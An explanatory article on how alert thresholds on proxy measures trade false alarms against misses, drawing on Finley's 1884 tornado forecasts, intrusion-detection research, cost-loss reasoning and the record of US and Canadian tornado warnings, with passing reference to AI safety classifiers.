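# Alert thresholds on proxy measures: false alarms in AI monitoring and in public warning services

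## What a proxy alert is and how its errors are counted

Many warning systems cannot observe the harm they are meant to prevent. A tornado may not have formed yet, or an intruder in a computer network may look like any other user. These systems instead track a proxy, which is something measurable that tends to be high when the harm is present or approaching. Weather services watch radar for rotation inside a storm, hospitals compute risk scores from patients' records, and AI companies run classifiers (programs that sort requests to their models and the models' outputs into allowed and flagged). The alert threshold is the value of the proxy at which the system issues an alert.

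Sometimes a proxy crosses the alert threshold and no harm follows, or harm occurs while the proxy stays below the threshold. Meteorologists began to argue in the 1880s about how to count these errors and how many to tolerate. Medicine and computer security now use the same few quantities, often under other names.

In a kitchen smoke alarm, the harm is a house fire, the proxy is the density of smoke at the detector, and the threshold is the density at which the horn sounds. Burnt toast can set off the horn, while a fire smouldering behind a closed door may not. A lower threshold would catch the smouldering fire sooner, but would also set off the horn when someone is frying food. If the horn sounds at so many meals that the nuisance outweighs the benefit of the extra warning, the alarm is over-triggering, and someone will probably take out the battery. A count of false alarms cannot establish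 over-triggering by itself, because it does not measure the nuisance or the benefit.

### Finley's tornado forecasts

In July 1884 Sergeant J. P. Finley of the US Army Signal Corps published the results of an experiment in tornado forecasting. From March to May, usually twice a day, he had used surface weather maps to class each of 18 districts in the central and eastern United States as favourable or unfavourable for tornadoes. The conditions on the map were his proxy, and the threshold was his own judgement of when they looked bad enough to class a district as favourable. Murphy (1996) pooled the results into a table of the four possible outcomes in *The Finley Affair*.

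| | Tornado | No tornado | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tornado forecast | 28 hits | 72 false alarms | 100 |
| No tornado forecast | 23 misses | 2,680 correct silences | 2,703 |
| Total | 51 | 2,752 | 2,803 |

All the usual measures are divisions of one part of this table by another.

| Measure | Definition | Finley |
|---|---|---|
| Base rate | harms ÷ all cases | 51 ÷ 2,803 = 1.8% |
| Probability of detection | hits ÷ (hits + misses) | 28 ÷ 51 = 55% |
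| False alarm ratio | false alarms ÷ all alerts | 72 ÷ 100 = 72% |
| False positive rate | false alarms ÷ all harmless cases | 72 ÷ 2,752 = 2.6% |
| Accuracy | (hits + correct silences) ÷ all cases | 2,708 ÷ 2,803 = 96.6% |

The false alarm ratio and the false positive rate have the same numerator, the 72 false alarms, but different denominators. People need the ratio to judge whether to believe an alert they have received, and the rate to estimate how often the system will alert them when they are in no danger.

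Finley published the accuracy of his forecasts. Two months later G. K. Gilbert replied that a forecaster who predicted "no tornado" on all 2,803 occasions, without looking at a map, would have scored 98.2%. That forecaster would also have missed all 51 tornadoes. Correct forecasts of no tornado make up nearly the whole table, so they largely determine the accuracy score.

Gilbert's remedy was to leave out the correct silences and divide the hits by the total of hits, misses and false alarms, which gives Finley 28 out of 123, or 23%. The philosopher C. S. Peirce instead imagined that an infallible forecaster had made some fraction of the predictions and a random guesser the rest, and he solved for that fraction. It equals the probability of detection minus the false positive rate, which is 52% for Finley. Later meteorologists rediscovered and renamed both scores, Murphy notes, and both are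 still in use. They reward different behaviour. If Finley had raised twice as many false alarms for the same 28 hits, Gilbert's score would drop from 23% to 14%, but Peirce's only from 52% to 50%. When the harm is rare, the false positive rate stays tiny almost whatever the forecaster does, so Peirce's score comes close to the probability of detection, as the Australian weather research centre CAWCR remarks in a worked example, *Finley Tornados*.

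Even specialists can misinterpret these measures. In the table, the odds that one of Finley's tornado forecasts would be a hit are 28 to 72, but the same CAWCR example gives them as roughly 45 to 1. The figure of 45 is the odds of a forecast when a tornado came (28 to 23) divided by the odds of a forecast when none came (72 to 2,680).

All of these numbers also depend on how accurately events were recorded. Finley required a funnel-shaped cloud inside the district during the forecast period, and he conceded that his roughly 800 reporting stations could not cover the territory. If nobody reported a tornado, a hit was counted as a false alarm, or a miss as a correct forecast of no tornado. The scores also depended on the district boundaries. A critic named Curtis scored Finley's forecasts for June 1885 at 21% by Gilbert's simple ratio, and at 40% when he included neighbouring districts.

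The count of correct silences is the most arbitrary of the four, because whoever draws up the table decides how many easy cases to include. If Finley had added another 2,752 correct silences for places where tornadoes hardly ever occur, his false positive rate would have halved to 1.3% and his accuracy would have risen to 98.3%. His probability of detection and false alarm ratio would not have changed.

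### Rare harms and the base rate

Finley issued an alert in only 2.6% of harmless cases, but most of his alerts were false because harmless cases outnumbered tornadoes by 54 to one. The rarer the harm, the larger the share of alerts that are false. For example, a monitor might check one million sessions on an online service, of which 100 are harmful. If it catches 99% of the harmful sessions and has a false positive rate of 1%, it produces 99 true alerts and misses one harmful session. It also produces 9,999 false alerts from the other 999,900 sessions, so fewer than one alert in a hundred is true.

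Most people who hear of a monitor that is right 99% of the time expect something else. The mistake is the base-rate fallacy: judging an alert by the quality of the detector and forgetting how common the harm is. Bayes' theorem puts the base rate back in. If *b* is the base rate, *H* the probability of detection and *F* the false positive rate, then

probability of harm given an alert = *bH* ÷ (*bH* + (1 − *b*)*F*).

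Axelsson (2000), in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, applied this to software that searches computer logs for break-ins. He imagined a small installation that writes a million log records a day and suffers two attempted intrusions, each of which leaves traces in about ten records, so about 2 in every 100,000 records are harmful. A detector that never misses an intrusion needs a false positive rate of about 1 in 100,000 for two-thirds of its alarms to be true. At that rate, a detector that catches only 70% of intrusions has 58% true alarms. If the false positive rate rises to 1 in 1,000, the share of true alarms falls to about 2%, even with perfect detection. When harms are this rare, that share depends almost entirely on the false positive rate.

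Axelsson admits that the frequencies in that argument are assumptions. He also had no experiments on how many false alarms a security officer will tolerate, so he relied on research from settings such as power stations and paper mills. He judged from it that most operators would have lost all trust in a device by the time half its alarms were false.

Real counts came much later, in *True Attacks, Attack Attempts, or Benign Triggers?* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2024), which analysed logs from the security operations centre (the office that watches a network for attacks) at the National Center for Supercomputing Applications in Illinois. Its network monitor raised 14.4 million alerts between December 2020 and July 2022, about 25,000 a day. The study tied 1,114 of them, or roughly 0.01%, to successful attacks. *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations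 Centers* (Ndichu, Ban and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, cites the same measurement as a sign that Axelsson's constraint still drives alert fatigue, the decline in reviewers' attention when they receive more alerts than they can examine.

Most of the alerts outside the 0.01% were not malfunctions. Some 27% of the alerts came from real attackers whose attempts failed. Another 49% were benign triggers, in which the rule matched what its writer intended but the centre had a good reason not to act, such as a weak encryption key on a machine that was off the public network and about to be retired. The researchers could not explain the remaining 24%. A benign trigger is the purest form of proxy error, since the measurement is correct and the harm is absent. Whether a failed attack counts as a false alarm depends on the definition of harm. The false alarm ratio is 99.99% if harm means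 a successful attack, and at most 73% if it means any attack.

One incident can also set off many alerts. A break-in in November 2021 set off 1,101, so it appears to account for nearly all of the 1,114. The first of these fired only after the break-in, when the intruder began to use the captured machine to scan others. The network alerts also failed to reveal 4 of the 11 successful attacks in the four years that Yang and colleagues examined. They caution that they studied one centre, with an unusually open research network, and had only its network alerts.

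### Moving the threshold and improving the proxy

An operator unhappy with an alert system's errors can move the threshold or look for a better proxy. A simple model from signal detection theory, which Ian Mason has set out for yes/no weather forecasts, separates the effects of the two. Each case gets a score on the proxy. The scores of harmless cases form a bell curve centred on 0 with a standard deviation of 1, and the scores of harmful cases form a curve of the same width centred further to the right. The distance between the two centres, in standard deviations, is called d′ (read "d-prime"). The threshold is a vertical line, and every case to its right triggers an alert. Harmful cases to the left of the line are misses, and harmless cases to the right are false alarms. Because the curves overlap, no threshold eliminates both kinds of error.

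The table works this out for 10,000 cases with a base rate of 1%, that is, with 100 harmful cases among them.

| d′ | Threshold | Hits | Misses | False alarms | False alarm ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0 | 98 | 2 | 4,950 | 98% |
| 2 | 1 | 84 | 16 | 1,571 | 95% |
| 2 | 2 | 50 | 50 | 225 | 82% |
| 2 | 3 | 16 | 84 | 13 | 46% |
| 3 | 2.5 | 69 | 31 | 61 | 47% |

As long as d′ stays at 2, any change of threshold that removes false alarms adds misses. Raising the threshold from 2 to 3 removes nearly all the false alarms, but 34 more harms go unannounced. The better proxy in the last row, with d′ at 3, has fewer misses and fewer false alarms than the old one had at a threshold of 2.

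Brooks and Correia (2018), in *Long-Term Performance Metrics for National Weather Service Tornado Warnings*, use this separation to interpret the record of American tornado warnings. If detections and false alarms fall together, forecasters have probably raised their threshold for warning, and their ability to tell one storm from another may not have changed. Brooks (2020) adds that for rare events the probability of detection responds strongly to the threshold, while the false alarm ratio changes little until almost no alerts are issued. Similarly, in the table, raising the threshold from 0 to 2 lowers detection from 98% to 50% but the false alarm ratio only from 98% to 82%.

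If the bell curves fit Finley's forecasts, his two rates correspond to a d′ of about 2.1. The imaginary monitor that catches 99% of harmful sessions with a false positive rate of 1% has a d′ of about 4.7. It discriminates far better than Finley did, but 99% of its alerts are false, compared with 72% of his, because the harm it is meant to detect is about 180 times rarer. False alarm ratios are therefore not a valid way to rank systems that detect different harms.

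In practice, a better proxy usually means a measurement closer to the harm. *Ruling the Unruly* (2025), a study of the rules that security centres use to detect intrusions, found that three kinds of rules gave analysts significantly more unnecessary work: rules that work through proxies, rules that do not distinguish successful attacks from failed ones, and rules that match a general characteristic of attacks in the hope of wider coverage. The last kind illustrates the trade-off in setting a threshold, where wider coverage brings more unnecessary alerts. The study also reports that one centre cut the workload without losing coverage by applying better design principles, which is what an increase in d′ would look like.

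The bell curves are a simplifying assumption. Real scores may have extra peaks or long tails. When harms are rare, the threshold is often far out in the tail, where a small error in the assumed shape of the curve greatly changes the estimated number of false alarms.

### When a mostly false alert is worth heeding

How many false alarms are too many depends on the cost of acting on an alert, *C*, and the loss that acting would prevent, *L*. If *p* is the probability of harm once the alert has fired, acting costs *C* whatever happens, and not acting costs *pL* on average. Acting therefore has the lower average cost when *C* is less than *pL*, or equivalently when *p* is greater than *C/L*, the cost-loss ratio.

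Roulston and Smith (2004), in *The Boy Who Cried Wolf Revisited*, derive the rule from Aesop's fable. Responding to a cry costs the village $60, because six villagers each lose an hour of work at $10 an hour. A wolf that takes three sheep at $200 each costs it $600. The cost-loss ratio is therefore a tenth, so the boy should cry wolf whenever he thinks there is more than a 10% chance of a wolf. As many as nine in ten of his cries could then be false, but the villagers in the story stop responding after two or three false alarms.

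*Predictability and economic value*, a paper from the European weather centre ECMWF, traces the cost-loss model to Ångström in 1922, but the idea behind it is older. In 1890 Nichols, an American who took part in the argument over Finley, wrote that a probability too low for an ordinary weather forecast might well justify a tornado warning, because much more is at stake with a tornado.

Now let the cost-loss ratio be 1/50. An alert that is false 49 times in 50 exactly breaks even: fifty responses cost 50*C*, and that equals the one loss they prevent. An alert that is false 48 times in 50 already saves twice what it costs. Stephenson (2025), in *The Economic Value of Forecasts in Reducing Extreme Total Losses*, gives the condition for a whole warning system. In the symbols used above, heeding its alerts beats never acting if

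*H/F* > (*C/L*) ÷ (1 − *C/L*) × (1 − *b*) ÷ *b*.

This is the same rule, rearranged. The share of true alerts must be larger than *C/L*, so the false alarm ratio must be smaller than 1 − *C/L*.

The same calculation applies to Finley's table. In CAWCR's formula, the total expense is *C* for every hit and every false alarm, plus *L* for every miss. For somebody with a cost-loss ratio of 1/50, the 100 alerts cost as much as 2 losses and the 23 misses add 23 more, for a total of 25. Never acting would have cost 51 losses, and taking precautions on all 2,803 occasions would have cost the equivalent of about 56. Even with a 72% false alarm ratio, the forecasts would have cut this person's expense by about half compared with never acting, provided that the precaution really prevented the loss. The forecasts beat both alternatives for anyone whose cost-loss ratio is between about 1/118 and 28/100.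 Above that range it is cheaper to ignore them, and below it to take the precaution every time.

The bell curves help to define over-triggering. With a d′ of 2, a base rate of 1% and a cost-loss ratio of 1/50, never acting on the proxy leads to 100 losses over 10,000 cases. A threshold of 3 reduces the total cost to the equivalent of about 85 losses, a threshold of 2 to about 56 and a threshold of 1 to about 49. The total is lowest, at about 45, with a threshold near 1.35. Lowering the threshold from 1.35 to 1 adds 10 hits and nearly 700 false alarms. Only about one in 71 of those extra alerts is true, fewer than the one in 50 needed to justify acting on them, so the system is over-triggering, even though acting on all its alerts is still better than ignoring them. At a threshold of 0 the total rises to 103, and people would do better to switch the system off. The false alarm ratios at thresholds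 of 1.35, 1 and 0 are 92%, 95% and 98%, and those percentages alone don't show which threshold is right.

### Trust, reviewers and other people's costs

The cost-loss rule minimises the average loss of a person who responds to every alert, can afford to respond, and bears all the costs, but each of these conditions can fail.

The cry-wolf effect is when people respond less to later alerts because earlier ones were false. Roulston and Smith model it by letting compliance fall as the false alarm ratio rises. They call this ratio the "false alarm rate", but Axelsson uses that name for the false positive rate. For Finley's forecasts, the false alarm ratio is 72% and the false positive rate is 2.6%, so readers have to check which one a paper means. In the simplest version of Roulston and Smith's model, the best threshold for a very cheap precaution is a probability of 58%, whereas the rule that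 ignores the cry-wolf effect would put it close to zero. At the time, the UK Met Office used a 60% threshold for its early warnings of severe weather, which people's intolerance of false alarms could justify.

It is unclear how much weight this deserves. The compliance curve in the model is an assumption, and Roulston and Smith say that its true form is poorly understood. Researchers have looked for it in areas such as tornado warnings. Even within the model, the benefit of a higher threshold shrinks to under 5% when confident forecasts are rare and users are very intolerant of false alarms, because such users act only on near-certain forecasts, which they hardly ever receive.

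Fear of a very large loss, by contrast, is a reason to lower the threshold and accept more false alarms. Stephenson considers a month of daily warnings for a hazard that strikes one day in 30, with a cost-loss ratio of 1/10. The average loss is lowest at a false positive rate of 8%, but the risk of a very large total loss is lowest at 23%. On his figures, moving from 8% to 23% would raise the false alarm ratio from about 84% to about 90%. At almost exactly that point, acting on the alerts costs as much on average as it saves. Someone who would be ruined by one very bad month still has good reason to choose the higher rate.

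The rule evaluates each alert separately and assumes that someone is always free to review the next one, so it doesn't account for limited reviewer capacity. If reviewers can open only 500 alerts from the monitor with 99 true alerts and 9,999 false ones, and cannot rank them, they will find about 5 of the harmful sessions. If a higher threshold cuts detection to 80% and the false positive rate to 0.05%, the monitor will raise 580 alerts, 80 of them true, and the same reviewers will find about 69 harmful sessions. The monitor now misses 20 harmful sessions instead of 1, but reviewers find about 14 times as many as before. The same calculation applies to people reviewing alerts on AI agents.

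At the centre that Yang and colleagues studied, automatic blocking handled 45% of the alerts, which left almost 13,800 a day for a team of nine. Ndichu and colleagues report that analysts cope with such a load by suppressing whole classes of alerts or skimming them by the tool's severity score. This adds a second threshold after the official one, and nobody may have tested it. Intruders can also exploit alert fatigue. Axelsson cites advice from as early as 1948 that an attacker should try to get around an ordinary electronic alarm during working hours, when the guards are used to false alarms.

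The people who bear the false alarms are not always the people the alerts protect. In the fable, the villagers who run up the hill also own the sheep. When a bank blocks suspicious card payments, however, the bank avoids the fraud while customers making legitimate payments have their cards declined. If a block costs the bank a thousandth of what a fraud would, the bank can tolerate up to 999 wrongly blocked customers for each fraud it stops, counting only its own costs. Counting the customer's trouble as a further cost *C*′ raises the lowest acceptable probability of fraud to (*C* + *C*′)/*L*. If that trouble is worth nine times the bank's own cost, the tolerable number drops to 99. Curtis had made a similar point by 1887 about how large an area a tornado forecast should cover. He wrote that a larger area would include more of the tornadoes, but the forecast might be less useful if it alarmed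 many more people for each one it helped.

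## Tornado warnings in the United States

The National Weather Service (NWS), the American government's forecasting agency, issues tornado warnings through 122 local offices. A warning covers a small area, usually for 30 to 60 minutes, and people inside it should take shelter at once. The agency's records of warnings and reported tornadoes go back to 1986, so researchers can trace what happened when forecasters changed their threshold for issuing warnings.

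### Rotation as a proxy for a tornado

Forecasters rely mainly on Doppler radar to decide whether to issue a tornado warning. The radar measures how fast raindrops and debris move towards or away from it. The air is probably rotating where strong motion towards the radar lies right beside strong motion away from it. The radar usually cannot resolve the tornado itself, because its beam widens and gets higher above the ground with distance. Even the lowest scan tilts half a degree upwards, and the Earth curves away beneath it, so at 100 km the beam is about 1.5 km above the ground. Rotation at that height is common above a tornado, but many rotating storms never produce one, and some tornadoes form under storms with little visible rotation.

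Forecasters also consider the winds, moisture and instability of the air around the storm, and reports from spotters and storm chasers. *Possible Influences on National Weather Service Tornado Warnings*, by Holiday, Baldwin and colleagues, reviews research reporting that forecasters depend heavily on radar rotation but differ in how much rotation persuades them to warn. A credible spotter report can settle a difficult decision. Forecasters are less likely to warn for a storm's first tornado than for later ones.

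Tornado warnings seem to be better when a tornado watch is in force. A watch covers a much larger area than a warning and means that tornadoes are possible. *Evaluation of NWS Watch and Warning Performance*, a study of the years 1997 to 2007, found a much higher probability of detection where a watch was in force, and slightly fewer false alarms. A lower warning threshold alone would have increased both detections and false alarms, so watches probably coincide with storms that are easier to judge.

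Some radar measurements are closer to the harm. When a tornado picks up debris, the radar detects a mix of irregular shapes at the centre of the rotation, which is strong evidence of a tornado. By then the tornado is already doing damage, so a forecaster who waits for debris will raise fewer false alarms but give no advance warning.

### How TORP turns wind shear into a probability

*The Tornado Probability Algorithm* (Sandmæl, Smith and colleagues, 2023) describes TORP, a program that automates part of this judgement. The researchers built it to replace an older detector that gave only a yes or a no.

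TORP first searches the lowest radar scan for azimuthal shear, the rate at which wind speed towards or away from the radar changes with distance across the beam. The threshold is 0.006 per second, or a change of 6 metres per second over one kilometre. At least four neighbouring radar cells must reach it, and by default they must lie within 160 km of the radar. In storm reports from 2011 to 2018, 92% of the samples with a tornado in progress exceeded this threshold, but so did 68% of the samples with severe weather of any kind. The threshold would make a poor alarm by itself, but TORP uses it only to pick out candidates for closer examination.

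For each candidate, TORP collects 62 measurements, most of them from within 2.5 km of the strongest rotation, and feeds them to a random forest, a set of 500 decision trees. Each tree applies a series of yes/no tests, such as whether the maximum shear exceeds a certain value, to place the candidate in a group of similar past cases. The tree's estimate is the share of cases in that group that were tornadoes, and TORP reports the average of the 500 estimates as its probability. Maximum shear has by far the most influence on the result.

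The forecaster can then choose a second threshold, on the probability. With a cut-off of 50%, TORP detected 57% of the tornadic cases in test data from 2017 and 2018, and half its alarms were false. These figures are not comparable with those for official warnings. The researchers tested whether a tornado was in progress at the moment of the scan, so a storm given a probability of 60% that produced its tornado a few minutes later could count as a false alarm. They also chose which harmless storms to include, which resulted in a base rate of 6.9%.

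An early version of TORP gave high probabilities to too many harmless storms, so the team added those false alarms to the training data. Poor-quality velocity data still cause false alarms, and TORP performs much worse in the western United States.

Forecasters did not have TORP in 2018, but Holiday and colleagues later applied it to that year's 2,010 tornado warnings. It produced no detection for 288 of them, because the rotation was below 0.006 per second or the radar data were faulty. Among the rest, a 30% cut-off would have kept about 80% of the tornadoes, with about 60% false alarms, while a 40% cut-off would have kept about 60% of the tornadoes, with slightly fewer false alarms. They recommend a cut-off in this range. They tested the cut-offs only on storms for which forecasters had already issued a warning, so the results do not show how many extra alarms TORP would raise elsewhere.

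They also tested a simple threshold on rotation speed. Raising it from 40 to 45 knots cut the share of tornadoes detected from about 30% to about 20%, but the share of alarms that were false stayed near 60%.

### Thirty years of warnings

Brooks and Correia compiled the record from 1986 to 2016 in *Long-Term Performance Metrics for National Weather Service Tornado Warnings*. They count a tornado as detected only if the warning came before it touched down. The table gives their figures for selected years as shares of all reported tornadoes.

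| Year | Warned in advance | Warned after touchdown | Never warned |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1986 | 26% | 8% | 66% |
| 1995 | 53% | 7% | 40% |
| 2003 | 72% | 8% | 21% |
| 2011 | 70% | 9% | 21% |
| 2014 | 47% | 12% | 41% |
| 2016 | 50% | 14% | 36% |

Much of the early improvement came from the Doppler radar network installed in the 1990s. Glahn (2005), an NWS scientist, points out that scores had begun to rise before the first new radar arrived in 1992. He also credits spotter networks, training, and better computer models and workstations. The false alarm ratio changed much less than detection, falling slowly and still near 75% between 2008 and 2011.

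The official average lead time rose from about 5 minutes in 1986 to over 12 in 2003 because forecasters warned of more tornadoes, not because they warned earlier. The average gives every tornado without advance warning a lead time of zero. Brooks and Correia show that when a warning did precede a tornado, it came 18.8 minutes ahead on average from 1986 to 2011, with no significant trend.

### The 2012 change

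Tornado warnings changed abruptly in 2012, when their usual length dropped from 45 minutes to 30. The average length had been shrinking slowly for decades, and this drop equaled more than 20 years of that trend. The share of tornadoes warned in advance fell from an average of 66% in 2008–2011 to 51% in 2013–2016. The false alarm ratio also fell, by roughly half as many percentage points. The average lead time of advance warnings dropped to 15.6 minutes.

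Shorter warnings explain part of this, because a 30-minute warning cannot give 40 minutes' notice and a tornado that forms after the warning has expired counts as a miss. But Brooks and Correia attribute more of the change to a higher threshold. Calls for fewer false alarms followed the tornadoes of spring 2011, particularly the one that struck Joplin, Missouri, and forecasters appear to have responded by requiring more evidence before they issued a warning. From 2012 to 2016, 12.4% of tornadoes received their first warning while already on the ground, almost 40% more than expected from the earlier trend, which is consistent with forecasters waiting for stronger evidence.

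Their evidence is circumstantial, because they had the warnings but not the forecasters' reasons, but they could rule out some other explanations. The mix of weak and strong tornadoes hardly changed, and it accounts for less than a tenth of the drop in detection. Years with fewer large outbreaks are harder for forecasters, but that should increase false alarms as well as misses. The performance of severe thunderstorm warnings, which had come under no similar pressure over false alarms, changed little or not at all in 2012.

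The lost detections were mostly of weak tornadoes, in the two lowest categories of the Enhanced Fujita (EF) scale, which runs from 0 to 5 and estimates wind speed from damage. Lead time shrank for tornadoes of all strengths. It is unclear how much the shorter lead times mattered. Brooks and Correia cite a 2008 study by the economists Simmons and Sutter that found fewer deaths with lead times up to about 15 minutes, but little or no further benefit from longer ones. If so, the cut from 18.8 to 15.6 minutes may have done little harm, and the lost detections matter more.

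### Why fewer false alarms cost so much detection

Brooks applied the bell-curve model to tornado warnings in 2004. The model requires a base rate, but nobody counts the storms for which a forecaster considered a warning and decided against it. Brooks assumed that one in ten of the storms that call for a real decision produces a tornado. Using that assumption, Brooks and Correia estimate that d′, the distance between the curves for harmless and tornadic storms, was between 1 and 1.35 in 2008–2011.

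A d′ of 1.2 roughly reproduces the performance of those years. The table shows the effect of moving the threshold, and its last row shows a better system.

| d′ | Threshold | Probability of detection | False alarm ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 0.5 | 76% | 79% |
| 1.2 | 0.76 | 67% | 75% |
| 1.2 | 1.0 | 58% | 71% |
| 1.2 | 1.2 | 50% | 67% |
| 1.2 | 2.0 | 21% | 49% |
| 1.5 | 1.06 | 67% | 66% |

Around the actual level of performance, detection changes about twice as much as the false alarm ratio, which matches what happened in 2012. Suppose forecasters face 1,000 difficult storms, 100 of them tornadic. At a threshold of 0.76, they issue 268 warnings, of which 67 are hits and 201 are false. At a threshold of 1.0, they issue 201 warnings, of which 58 are hits and 143 are false. The higher threshold eliminates 29% of the false alarms, but the false alarm ratio drops by only 4 points because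 the total number of warnings also falls. An agency that judges itself by the ratio therefore sees little improvement from each increase and has to keep raising the threshold, missing more tornadoes each time.

About one in seven of the warnings removed by that step was a hit. Raising the threshold is therefore worthwhile only if a one-in-seven chance of a tornado is too small to justify sheltering, which means a cost-loss ratio above about 1/7. Brooks and Correia knew of no study that had estimated the costs. In the table's last row, a d′ of 1.5 lowers the false alarm ratio to 66% and leaves detection at 67%.

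Glahn objected that the one-in-ten figure is an assumption with no stated rule for separating difficult storms from easy ones. As radar and training improve, some difficult storms become easy, so the base rate among the remaining difficult ones may drift. This change in the mix of storms could look like a change in forecasters' threshold. Brooks and Correia replied in part that the assumed value affects the size of the results but not their direction, and that fits to several years of data make a base rate as low as 5% or as high as 20% unlikely. A change of threshold also explains the sudden break in 2012 more easily than a gradual drift does.

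### Separate targets for linked measures

*Reevaluating Performance in the Statistical Metrics for National Weather Service Tornado Warnings* (Schoor, Gibbs and Camp, 2018) explains that a federal law, the Government Performance and Results Act of 1993, underlies the official statistics on tornado warnings. The National Weather Service has separate goals for three measures: a probability of detection of at least 72%, a false alarm ratio of at most 71% and an average lead time of at least 13 minutes.

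An independent research institute evaluated the results, and the Commerce Department's inspector general published the evaluation in July 2025. In *Independent Evaluation of the National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration's National Weather Service*, Bewley, Brinson and colleagues (2025) found that the agency had met its false alarm goal in 9 of the previous 12 years but had missed its detection and lead time goals in all 12. They could not establish why detection and lead time had declined after 2011, but noted that a higher threshold for issuing warnings would be consistent with the declines.

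Under the model, no threshold would have met both the detection and the false alarm goals. With a d′ of 1.2, a threshold that met the goal of a 71% false alarm ratio would have given 58% detection, and one that met the goal of 72% detection would have given a false alarm ratio of about 77%. Meeting both goals would take a d′ of about 1.4. The gap is somewhat smaller in practice, because the official detection score gives partial credit for warnings issued after touchdown.

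Meeting the lead-time goal depends partly on how many tornadoes are detected. If unwarned tornadoes count as zero minutes, a 13-minute average requires advance warning of 69% of tornadoes when those warnings average 18.8 minutes, and of 83% when they average 15.6 minutes. Shorter lead times and fewer detections both lowered the official average after 2012. A lower warning threshold would help meet the detection and lead-time goals but make the false-alarm goal harder to meet.

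Gerapetritis and Pelissier point out in *The Critical Success Index and warning strategy* (2004) that an office missing one goal can adjust its warning strategy to correct that measure. This is quicker than improving the science, since a forecaster can raise the threshold during the next storm, but another measure then gets worse. Brooks and Correia recommend setting the detection and false alarm goals together. To see whether skill has changed, they would track d′ or, less ideally, the critical success index, which Gilbert proposed in 1884.

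An average over all tornadoes also gives most weight to the least dangerous ones. Bewley and colleagues report that tornadoes rated EF0 to EF2 make up 97% of the total. The NWS has met the lead-time goal since 2008 for the strongest tornadoes, those rated EF3 or higher. Sherburn, Nagele and Treadway (2024), in *Warning Performance Analytics through the Lens of a Tornado's Lifecycle*, likewise criticise the targets for not varying with a tornado's intensity. Performance also differed widely between local offices, even those with similar numbers of tornadoes. The evaluators did not find the cause, but differences in forecasters' personal thresholds would produce this pattern.

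The published lead time for tornado warnings is overstated. Public documents define lead time as the time from the warning to the tornado, but since October 2007 the National Weather Service has calculated it by dividing each tornado into one-minute segments and averaging the segments' lead times. For example, a tornado near Dallas in December 2022 lasted 16 minutes, and the warning came 7 minutes after touchdown. Under the public definition, the lead time is zero. Under the method in use, the seven unwarned segments count as zero and the ten warned ones count as 0 to 9 minutes, for an average of 2.65 minutes. Over all tornadoes, the method adds 0.85 minutes, or 12%, which implies that the average is about 7 minutes under the public definition and about 8 as published. Both are far below the goal of 13 minutes.

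### Canada's figures

In Canada, the Northern Tornadoes Project's *2025 Tornado Warning Performance Assessment* (2025) covers 179 tornadoes and 338 warnings from 2023 and 2024. The probability of detection was 36%, against a national target of 50%, and the false alarm ratio was 81%. At least 10 minutes' warning was given for 20.7% of tornadoes, against a target of 60%. Forecasters issued a warning before the tornado in 26% of cases, the same share as in the United States in 1986. They issued no warning for 63% of tornadoes.

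These results look poor even though the scoring is generous. The project counts a warning as a hit if it was issued up to ten minutes after the tornado began, to allow for brief tornadoes that dissipate before a warning can go out. It also counts three hits when one warned region has three tornadoes.

Canada has both more misses and more false alarms than the United States, so a different threshold cannot explain the gap. Canadian forecasters evidently have more trouble telling which storms will produce tornadoes. Limited radar coverage explains little of the gap, since detection within Doppler range was still only 38%. The type of storm matters more. Detection was 56% for tornadoes from supercells, which are large storms with long-lived rotation, but only 17% for tornadoes from lines of storms. Landspouts, which are usually weak tornadoes from loosely organised storms, rarely have an identifiable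 radar signature.

The Northern Tornadoes Project lists national targets, but none for false alarms. It explicitly says that reducing false alarms matters less than warning of every tornado rated EF2 or higher. In 2023 and 2024, forecasters issued warnings for only 10 of the 19 such tornadoes. The project recommends issuing more warnings, which it expects to raise detection without adding much to the false alarm ratio. That expectation is plausible given the bell curves, and the recommendation is the opposite of what American forecasters did in 2012.

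### What counts as a false alarm

An American warning counts as false if no tornado is reported inside the warned area while the warning is in force. If a tornado touches down a kilometre outside the boundary, the warning is a false alarm and the tornado also counts as a miss, unless another warning covers the spot. People just inside the boundary might reasonably think that the warning was right. A longer warning or a larger area would turn some of these near misses into hits, but with the drawback that Curtis had pointed out in Finley's day.

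Until October 2007 the NWS warned whole counties. It then switched to smaller areas drawn around the storm's likely path. Brooks and Correia found no noticeable change in detection or lead time at the switch. The main benefit was that fewer people were warned needlessly, which the false alarm ratio doesn't measure because it counts warnings rather than people. If an agency halves the area of every warning and the same share turn out false, it needlessly alarms about half as many people, but its false alarm ratio stays the same.

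Nearly every tornado warning passes without damage to a given home in the warned area. If each warning covers 600 square miles, 70% of warnings are false, and a tornado damages one square mile in each of the rest, a particular house is hit in about one warning in 2,000. In about 600 of the other 1,999, the house is spared but the NWS counts the warning as correct. Whether residents remember those 600 as false alarms may depend on whether they heard about damage in the next town.

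Unreported tornadoes still distort the count, as they distorted Finley's. Glahn adds that NWS staff search harder for evidence of a tornado where they had expected one, which improves the scores. In the 2018 warnings that Holiday and colleagues examined, the share of true alarms was highest, at nearly 40%, in the most densely populated third of warned areas, perhaps because someone is more likely to see a tornado there.

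### Testing the cry-wolf effect

The case for the 2012 change depends on whether false alarms make people less likely to act on later warnings. In *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties*, Simmons and Sutter looked for this effect in deaths and injuries, using the fact that the false alarm ratio varies across the country. They fitted a regression model to casualties from tornadoes between 1986 and 2004 to test whether, with other factors held constant, a tornado harmed more people in areas with a higher ratio.

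An increase of one standard deviation (a measure of the typical spread between areas) in the false alarm ratio was associated with 12% to 29% more expected deaths and 14% to 32% more expected injuries. The result held whether they calculated the ratio over larger or smaller areas and over longer or shorter periods. They also estimated that the national decline in false alarms over those years had reduced deaths by 4% to 11%.

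False alarms and lead time had effects of about equal size on casualties. Simmons and Sutter concluded that the NWS could not save lives by accepting more false alarms in exchange for better detection, or worse detection in exchange for fewer false alarms. If that was still true in 2012, the higher threshold did not reduce casualties on net. Their data end in 2004, so their study does not test this directly.

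The study compares places, and places with many false alarms may differ in ways the model leaves out. For example, they may be more rural or farther from a radar, which could affect both the recorded false alarm ratio and people's chances of surviving. Deaths also provide little data. In its reply to the inspector general, the NWS's parent agency said that fewer than 1.5% of tornadoes kill anyone, and that half of the deadly ones kill a single person. The most important limitation is that the regression includes no data on how people responded to the warnings. The cry-wolf explanation requires people to notice the false alarms, lose confidence and then fail to shelter, and casualty figures cannot confirm any of those steps.

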